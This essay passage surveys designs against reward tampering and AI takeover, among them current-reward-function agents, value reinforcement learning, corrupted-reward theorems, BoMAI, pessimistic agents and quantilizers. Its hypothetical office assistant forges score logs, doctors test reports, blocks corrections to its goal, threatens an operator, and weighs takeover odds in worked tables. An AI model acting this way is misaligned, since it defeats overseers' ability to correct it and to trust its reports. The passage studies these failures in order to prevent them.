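The argument also assumes that a change to the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own later behaviour. This assumption can be false if others can read the function. Suppose a customer's AI system would sign contracts only with an assistant whose reward function rewarded candour. The assistant could then win contracts by rewriting its function to reward candour, and that change might score well under its current function.

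### The rocks-and-diamonds test

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report training both types of agent in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds game. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the grid contains words that the agent can push to change the rules. At the start, the words are arranged so that diamonds earn reward. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent can get the most reward by pushing the reward word until rocks count instead, and then collecting rocks.

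The standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered that it could tamper with its reward. The current-reward-function agent did not tamper. It received less reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds, which was the task.

The successful agent learned separate estimates for the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area, and the words on the grid determined which one it maximised. It did not plan with a model of the world. It could still push the word by accident, and would then start collecting rocks. The experiment shows that the principle can work in a trained agent when researchers have already separated the possible goals and labelled the part of the world that selects between them. Nobody has separate estimates like these for good contracts and contracts that merely score well.

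### Protecting the function or ignoring its future

An agent that judges everything by its current reward function still has to assume something about what it will do after that function changes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that predicts its later self will pursue the new function from one that plans as if its later self would keep pursuing the current one.

Suppose the firm will install a new scoring program after the current job. Today's program rates the assistant's usual work at 0.7 per job but would rate the work that the new program will encourage at only 0.2. The assistant could give up the current job to block the update.

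| Version | Predicted value of allowing the update | Predicted value of blocking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects its present function | 0.7 + 0.2 × 99 = 20.5 | 0.7 × 99 = 69.3 | Blocks it |
| Ignores future changes | 0.7 + 0.7 × 99 = 70 | 0.7 × 99 = 69.3 | Allows it |

In the protecting version's diagram, a new chain runs from the agent's action to tomorrow's program, then to what the agent does tomorrow, and then to the contracts that today's program evaluates. The agent now has an incentive to keep its reward function as it is rather than make it more generous. This helps against hackers and accidents, but it also gives the agent an incentive to stop the firm from correcting a mistake in the program.

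Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an expert and a fool chase the agent to tell it what to collect. The protecting agent runs from both. It adopts the view of whichever one catches it first and from then on flees only the other, because it protects whatever function it currently holds.

The ignoring version lets people change its reward function because it wrongly predicts that the change won't affect what it does. Judged by its current reward function, allowing the update is actually worth 20.5, the same as for the protecting version. Because of the same error, the ignoring version would walk over a tile that reversed its reward function if that was the shortest route. The office assistant might likewise delete the firm's update software to free disk space, without intending to avoid correction.

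Such an agent may also do things that correction can't undo. Suppose its function rewards diamonds, and it can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. Even if it understands that its user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the function once they are made, it starts the process because its current function favours more diamonds. Designers could try to write a function that penalises such irreversible steps, but Everitt and colleagues regard it as an open question whether anyone could specify one robustly for complex environments.

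Developers might get one version without meaning to, depending on which reinforcement learning method they use. On-policy methods estimate the value of what the agent will actually do, and may produce the protecting version. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of acting as well as possible from now on, and may produce the ignoring version.

### False beliefs, bad goals and installation

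Even a perfect current-reward-function agent can feed its reward function false information. If the scoring program reads a test report, the assistant can doctor the report without changing the program. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by applying the reward function to the beliefs the agent would form using its current way of interpreting evidence. An assistant that had doctored a report would know that the software still didn't run, so it would give itself a low score.

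The evaluation then depends entirely on those beliefs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his design needs an accurate model, but answers that a bad model causes simpler failures than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that errors in the model become errors in the utility function, and that any learned model is only an approximation because the agent has limited experience and computing power. His reply works for mistakes that harm the agent itself. It is less reassuring for an assistant that also counts customers who have given up complaining as satisfied. Such an assistant could work competently for years with that mistake central to its goal.

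The agent may also damage its own beliefs without wanting to. Tomasik argues that an AI system will usually be either too stupid to know how to wirehead or clever enough to see that it shouldn't. He concedes that it might still wirehead by accident, through a bad belief update or a change to its code whose effects it didn't foresee. He calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves.

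A utility function can be wrong from the start, and none of these designs would correct it. If the firm that scored its assistant by the number of complaints closed gave that rule to a current-reward-function agent, the agent would leave the scoring program alone but keep closing complaints without solving them. The protecting version would also try to stop the firm from replacing the rule. Tomasik expects the goal to remain hard to specify, because even distinguishing human beings from inanimate matter takes many principles that people treat as common sense.

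The most practical difficulty is getting the intended function into the agent. In theory, the designer writes u and the agent maximises it, but a language model trained by policy gradients has no component that holds u. The scoring program is part of the training software, and Turner and Cohen disagree about what the trained network comes to value. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave this question aside and analyse the objective that designers set, without asking whether a trained network would adopt a different one. In their account of the experiment, they expect most model-based agents to be fairly easy to convert and model-free ones to be harder.

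Developers could build a planner around a language model, with the model predicting what each plan would lead to and a separate program judging the predictions. The planner would then have an explicit reward function that people could inspect. But the predictions would come from a trained network, and if developers trained that network on how well its plans scored, it might learn to make optimistic predictions. People couldn't tell which goal the planner had just from its good work on ordinary jobs.

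### Takeover without wireheading

Suppose the installation succeeds, and the office assistant values the world and leaves the log alone, but its goal is wrong. It may still have a motive for takeover, which differs from a pure reinforcement learning agent's motive in several ways.

| | Pure reinforcement learning agent | World-valuing agent with a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | High reward at every step it counts | Some state of the world, such as as many signed contracts as possible |
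| How cheaply people can satisfy it | Very cheaply, if it trusts them to keep the reward coming | Cheaply if the goal is modest, and never fully if more is always better |
| Whether successors help it | Only if they bring it reward | Yes, if they share its goal |
| Whether it gains from resisting correction | Only if the correction would lower its reward | Yes, if the correction would change its goal, though the version that ignores future changes doesn't see this |

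How strong an agent's motive for takeover is depends heavily on its goal. The next table shows the chance of success above which each agent would prefer takeover to cooperation, assuming γ = 0.99, no replacement hazard and a value of zero for a failed attempt. The figures are illustrative, and the world-valuing agents are the protecting version.

| Agent and situation | Value of cooperating | Value of a successful takeover | Attempts takeover above |
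|---|---|---|---|
| Pure agent, average reward 0.6 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The same agent, after the firm changes which work it rewards but still gives 0.6 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Wants this firm's accounts accurate, which they are at a level of 0.95 | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| The same agent, if retraining after this job would reduce that to 0.1 | 10.85 | 100 | 11% |
| Wants as many signed contracts as possible, with 1 per job now and 1,000 after takeover | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

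A pure agent that is still working honestly is easy to redirect. If the firm decides it prefers short contracts to long ones, the agent writes short contracts and its return is unaffected. It resists only when people threaten its reward, by shutting the agent down or by restoring a log it has forged. The accounts agent looks much safer, but its threshold falls from 95% to 11% when somebody tries to redirect it.

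The ignoring version would not foresee the retraining, so its threshold would stay at 95% instead of falling. But this design would not solve the problem of the agent that wants as many contracts as possible. People are an obstacle to that agent because they control the office, the computers and the customers, even if they never touch its utility function. It can also foresee that a disconnected server will draft no contracts. This agent has no wish to wirehead or to prevent correction of its goal, yet it would still gamble on a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over if it had to choose now.

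Tomasik expects something similar on a larger scale. He thinks simple reinforcement learning systems, about as intelligent as animals, would be too limited to cause human extinction. Systems that pursue goals in terms of their beliefs about the world, he thinks, might be clever enough to seize the Earth's resources, and would most likely then colonise space for computing power and protection. Much of this contrast comes from the difference in intelligence, though. The pure agent in Cohen's argument also has a detailed model of the world, and would be as capable of seizing resources as an agent with goals about the world. Tomasik also claims that almost any goal would lead to expansion. Thorstad's objection applies here, since an agent whose goal is to balance one firm's books would have little use for another planet, except perhaps as a precaution.

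A like-minded successor gives a world-valuing agent less reason to hurry, but it can also leave the agent with less to lose by failing. Suppose accurate accounts are worth 60 to an assistant under the firm's control and 100 after a takeover. If the firm would replace the assistant after a failed attempt with one that kept the accounts just as well, failure would also be worth 60, and any chance of success would be worth taking. If the replacement would keep them half as well, failure would be worth 30, and an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success was above about 43%. The pure agent, shut down after a failed attempt, would get 0 however good its successor was.

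The two agents also have different deadlines. A pure agent's deadline is its replacement, whereas a world-valuing agent that protects its values may accept replacement by a successor that shares them but treat its own retraining as an emergency. Before it is replaced, a pure agent will be tempted by small hacks, such as a forged score that lasts a few jobs, and people may catch some of them. An agent that cares only about contracts has no use for a forged score unless a low one would get it retrained, so people could have much less warning before it attempted something serious.

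## Agents that treat reward as evidence or limit how they pursue it

Designers of a world-valuing agent must be able to specify its goal. Reward removes this requirement, because an operator can score a contract without being able to define a good one. Several designs try to keep this advantage while removing the agent's motive to seize the reward signal. Some have the agent treat each score as evidence of what the operator wants. Others still have it maximise reward, but restrict how far its plans can reach, which risks it will take or how hard it searches for the best plan.

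### Learning the goal from the score

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that doesn't know its own utility function. It assigns a probability to each function in a list of candidates and revises these probabilities whenever it receives a reward. An office assistant built this way wants whatever its operator wants, and uses the scores she gives it as evidence of what that is.

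Treating reward as evidence doesn't stop the assistant from wireheading. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the operator values sound contracts and a 20% chance that she is happy with blank pages. A sound contract is worth 0.7 on either hypothesis, while a blank page is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The assistant could hand in a blank page and forge a score of 1. On reading that score, it would conclude that she likes blank pages and that its work was perfect. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the contract at 0.7. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that loses on purpose, makes its sensors report full reward, and so "learns" that losing was the aim. They prove that an agent of this kind, left unconstrained, values every action exactly as a reward maximiser would.

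Their remedy is a rule about which actions the agent may consider. The assistant makes two predictions about a state s that an action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that it will read reward r in the log. C(r | s) is the probability that the operator's real preferences would produce r, given what the assistant believes about them now. The rule permits an action only if, for every reward and every state the action might lead to,

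B(r | s) = C(r | s)

For the forged blank page, the assistant is certain to read a 1 but sees only a 20% chance that the operator would really give one, so the rule forbids the forgery. The rule allows an unforged blank page, since both probabilities are 20%, but that page is worth only 0.2, so the assistant writes the contract.

A permitted action can't shift the agent's beliefs about the goal in a direction it could predict. If the assistant hands in an unforged blank page, it has a 20% chance of becoming sure she likes blank pages and an 80% chance of becoming sure she doesn't, so on average its belief stays at 20%. Forgery would raise the average to 100%. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change what you believe, but deciding to look shouldn't. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks the rule.

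Under this rule, an action's value equals its expected utility given the agent's present beliefs, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating the evidence. Designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading. They could build an agent that maximises this expected utility directly, but it would have a reason to stop itself from learning, like the agent that protects its present reward function.

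The key assumption is that the two predictions agree whenever the sensors are intact. Designers therefore have to give the candidate functions starting probabilities that fit the agent's predictions of reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving these probabilities from a few situations known to be free of tampering. Two such situations were enough in their experiment, a toy world with 20 states and ten candidate functions. A standard reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the agent restricted by the rule could choose only states with intact sensors.

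The proof covers only one action and one reward, and the paper leaves longer sequences as an open question. The rule also permits some delusions. If every candidate function would give 0 in some position, the rule allows a sensor jammed at 0, though the agent has no reason to jam it. A more practical problem is that if a fault fills the score log with 1s, ordinary drafting also violates the rule, so the assistant can't continue working until it repairs the log.

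The rule does not protect people's control. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the operator would rate the results of a takeover at 1, and thinks the results would otherwise be worth 0. The takeover then has an expected value of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for honest work. The rule permits the takeover as long as it doesn't distort the scores.

### Rewards that may be false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked how much any agent could learn from rewards that might be wrong. In their model, every state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measured an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent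 that knew the truth from the start.

Their first result is an impossibility theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, then every world has a mirror world in which a state worth x is worth 1 − x instead, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. Behaviour that earns an average true reward of 0.9 in one world earns 0.1 in the other. So no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. The robot might leave the shower to bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the reward for cakes is the false one.

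So the designers have to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are plentiful, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, a reward maximiser may do about as badly as possible, and so may an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret of both is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

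The second agent fails because it can learn about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower. If a state's reward reading is too high, no observation from within that state contradicts it, but feedback from other states can. For example, suppose a house has two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and the sensors are faulty in at most one of them. If a robot can measure each room only from inside it, and reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom, those values could be correct, but both rooms could also be worth 0, or both worth 1. If the robot instead gets a report on both rooms while it is in each of them, and both reports give the kitchen 0 and the bathroom 1, the reports must be right, because any other values would require faults in both rooms.

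More generally, let k be the largest possible number of corrupt states. An agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from a state known to be sound, or from more than 2k states. If k is 2, five states are enough, because at most two can be corrupt and the other three form a majority. Everitt and colleagues think people could meet these conditions by giving careful evaluations while the agent is back in the laboratory. They think the agent could also learn values from stories, which it can hear almost anywhere and which can describe almost anything. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if no state is corrupt.

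In the office, the firm could ask staff at another site to score written descriptions of what an assistant might do, including "fills the log with 1s". This takes staff time, and the descriptions have to cover situations that nobody wants the assistant to be in. The scores would also discourage takeover if the staff gave low scores to descriptions of takeovers.

The weak point is the assumption that only a limited number of viewpoints are corrupt. An assistant that forges a central log falsifies the score it will read wherever it goes, and one that can also edit the reports from the other site can control the outcome of the vote. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's own actions can change the corruption. Their result is much more useful for helping an agent that might encounter false reward by accident than for restraining one that can create it.

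### A supervisor misread

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the agent receives no score. It shares a reward function with a person, but only the person knows it, and the agent infers it from what she does. Researchers disagreed about whether such an agent could wirehead. Some argued that it would have no reason to corrupt its observations, since it uses them only as evidence. Others replied that it still sees only a signal, which can be wrong in the same way as a reward.

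Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which it goes wrong. In the office version, the assistant can run in normal mode or fast mode, and it can choose the mode itself or let the operator press a button. The operator wants normal mode. In fast mode, however, a fault makes the assistant see her press "fast" whenever she presses "normal". Her button works only half the time, so on half of these occasions the assistant sees her ask for fast mode and then sees the mode change to normal.

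Two explanations fit equally well:

- She wants normal mode, the assistant is misreading her, and the "normal" button works half the time.
- She wants fast mode, the assistant is reading her correctly, and the "fast" button fails half the time.

More observations can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same observations. While the assistant is in normal mode, her buttons don't affect whether it enters fast mode, so it can't learn which mode she prefers from what she does there. If it assumes that faults in its own perception are rare, it settles on the second explanation and switches itself to fast mode permanently.

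Everitt and colleagues call fast mode a "wireheading state". But the assistant hasn't tried to take control of anything, and on a narrower definition of wireheading this is an honest misunderstanding. The example still refutes the claim that treating signals as evidence is enough. An intelligent agent may find other states in which all the available evidence wrongly points to high reward. Everitt and colleagues concede that the example is much more contrived than the equivalent for a reward maximiser, so these agents may be less vulnerable. The operator could also break the deadlock by telling the assistant what she prefers while it is in normal mode.

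An agent that correctly learned everything the operator wanted would have no motive for a takeover she opposed. Until then, protection against a takeover depends on what the agent infers, and in this example its inferences lead it to ignore her permanently.

### An agent in a sealed room

In the University of Oxford article, Cohen asked whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the assumptions of his argument. He had already published two attempts, both with agents that still maximise reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the first, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

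BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximizes only the reward from the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

A short horizon by itself removes the motive for a slow takeover, but a fast enough agent might still take over within the episode. The room removes the motive for this too, because the episode ends when the operator leaves. Suppose an episode lasts 100 messages, BoMAI averages a reward of 0.7 on each, and it persuades the operator to leave after message 40 to act on its behalf. It keeps the 28 it has earned but loses the 42 it could have expected from the remaining messages, and nothing the operator does outside can add to its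 reward for that episode.

Cohen and colleagues point out a loophole in their own design. The rewards for a finished episode remain in the computer's memory. BoMAI might model its reward as the stored number, which it could alter by tricking an operator into starting a process that later changes it. This is the proximal model again, and honest scoring can't rule it out.

BoMAI's prior favors world models that need little memory to make predictions during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's prior weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less probable. A model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory use isn't penalized. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to track those events during the episode, when the memory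 this takes lowers its prior weight.

The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of this dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues observe that successful agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments. They call this a proof of concept, but it is weak evidence for a claim about how an extremely capable agent would represent its own memory chips.

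Given the assumption, they show that with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will almost certainly lose any incentive to affect the outside world eventually, while earning at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. Their reasons for trusting it before then are only informal. They expect it to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

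The design guards against takeover but not against wireheading through the operator. BoMAI has an incentive to convince her, whether or not its answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can check an answer later, find the fault, and begin the next episode by asking for the best argument against a new proposal. BoMAI could also threaten her into typing a reward of 1 every time. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, so she could defeat the threat by doing nothing after she leaves the room. This is reasonable if she knows which of her actions would carry out the threat, but she might carry it out unknowingly.

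BoMAI's restrictions make it much less useful. It can give only written advice, which the operator has to score before anyone tries it. She could reward a proposed drug for looking promising, but not for curing a patient. An assistant that emails customers all day couldn't do its job from BoMAI's sealed room.

### Judging a plan by its worst case

The second attempt, which doesn't need a room, comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent selects its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It scores each plan by the lowest return that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score.

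Suppose the office assistant is deciding whether to edit the log. Honest work is worth 70 under every model. The assistant gives 90% probability to a model in which nobody notices the edit and editing is worth 100, and 8% to one in which the operator notices and shuts the assistant down, so editing is worth 0. Many unlikely models share the other 2%. A pure agent values editing at 90 or more, so it edits the log. A pessimist with β = 0.85 does the same, because the first model alone covers more than 85%. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also has to include the second model, which lowers the worst case for editing to 0, so it works honestly.

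An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a person or a program known to be safe. It defers to the mentor when it judges that the mentor might do clearly better than its own worst case, and also when every plan has a worst case of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and almost never needs to defer. It can also earn more than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns ½, the agent learns to favour the first.

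Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, there is a model that matches the true world exactly, except that reward falls to 0 for ever once the event occurs. Until then, this model fits every observation as well as the true one does. If β is high enough to keep the model in the agent's set, any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of 0, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. The argument for wireheading also relied on a wrong hypothesis about reward that experience could never rule out, but here such a hypothesis keeps the agent cautious.

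The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is how probable the doomed version is compared with it. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A long apprenticeship, in which the mentor makes every choice, can raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. At w = 50%, the agent needs β = 0.999995.

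This design could block both wireheading and takeover if neither has happened before and the mentor never causes either. But if the mentor sometimes edits the log to correct typing errors, "someone edits the log" is no longer a new event, although "someone fills it with 1s for work nobody did" still is. An event that takes a long program to describe gets a small c, so a given β may not cover it.

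The pessimistic agent is as wary of good unprecedented events as of bad ones. For example, the first contract under a new law is unprecedented, so an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might leave it to the mentor. Neither BoMAI nor the pessimistic agent could run on a real computer in its general form, because each would have to weigh an enormous number of models of the whole world.

### Choosing at random among good plans

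Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler restraint in her 2016 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a trusted baseline, such as the plans a competent human clerk might come up with. It ranks these plans by predicted reward, keeps the best fraction f, and picks one of those at random in proportion to how likely the clerk was to choose it.

Suppose the office assistant draws 1,000 equally likely plans from the clerk's repertoire. One forges the log and has the highest predicted reward. The other 999 are honest, with true values spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.

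| Share of plans kept | Average value of the honest plans kept | Chance of forgery per job | Chance of at least one forgery in 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, which amounts to imitating the clerk | 0.70 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Best 10% | 0.97 | 1% | 63% |
| Best 1% | 0.997 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| The single best | None kept | 100% | 100% |

Keeping only the best tenth of plans gives most of the benefit. Going from there to the best hundredth makes forgery ten times as likely and adds less than 0.03 to the value of an honest plan. A quantiliser that keeps the best fraction f of plans can make any plan at most 1/f times as likely as it was for the clerk, even if nobody recognises the plan as dangerous. Its safety therefore depends on the assumption that the clerk would very rarely do anything disastrous.

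The same limit applies to takeover. If the clerk would come up with a workable takeover once in a billion plans, a quantiliser that keeps the best tenth would choose one at most once in a hundred million. The limit is weaker if the agent quantilises each action separately instead of whole plans. If a takeover takes five unusual steps, the tenfold increases multiply, and the takeover could become 100,000 times as likely as it was for the clerk. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to choosing a policy for a sequence of decisions, where the reward function contains an unknown penalty. It gives an efficient algorithm for environments with a finite number of states.

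A quantiliser is unlikely to choose a catastrophic plan, but it is also unlikely to choose a brilliant one. If only one in a million of a clerk's plans would solve a problem, a quantiliser that picks at random from the best tenth of them will choose a working plan at most once in 100,000 tries, on average.

Everitt and colleagues tested a version without a human baseline. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, its average regret with the right threshold is at most about 0.06. The test used a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column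 gives the expected reward if the agent chose evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser usually did far better, but its results varied widely between runs because a run that settled on the corrupt tile earned nothing. Both thresholds should admit the same tiles, so the figure of 0.05 is hard to explain from the definition alone.

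An agent can safely explore every state on a grid, but in an office the assistant would have to try forging the log, along with every other disastrous action available to it, before it began to be careful. A baseline taken from human behaviour avoids this.

### Doubts and missing tests

In a 2022 paper, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne review myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, and set out their biggest concerns with them. These approaches include the ideas behind BoMAI and the pessimist, which two of the three helped to design. The proximal model that Cohen and colleagues describe is also a problem for any agent that learns its goal from a signal. Value reinforcement learning has to exclude this model through its rule and its starting probabilities, and BoMAI through its penalty on memory. If the designers get these wrong, honest feedback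 won't correct the mistake.

The experiments on value reinforcement learning and corrupted rewards used worlds of 20 and 25 states, and the results for BoMAI and the pessimist are theorems. No one appears to have published a test of any of these complete designs on a large language model in 2025 or 2026.

Quantilisation would be the easiest to try. Developers could draw 1,000 plans from a model trained to imitate careful clerks, score them, and pick one of the best 100 at random. The hard part would be finding a trustworthy baseline model. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the Hugging Face incident, so a model from late in such training would be a poor choice. If a model cheats in one plan out of ten, and those plans score highest, the best tenth will all be cheating plans.
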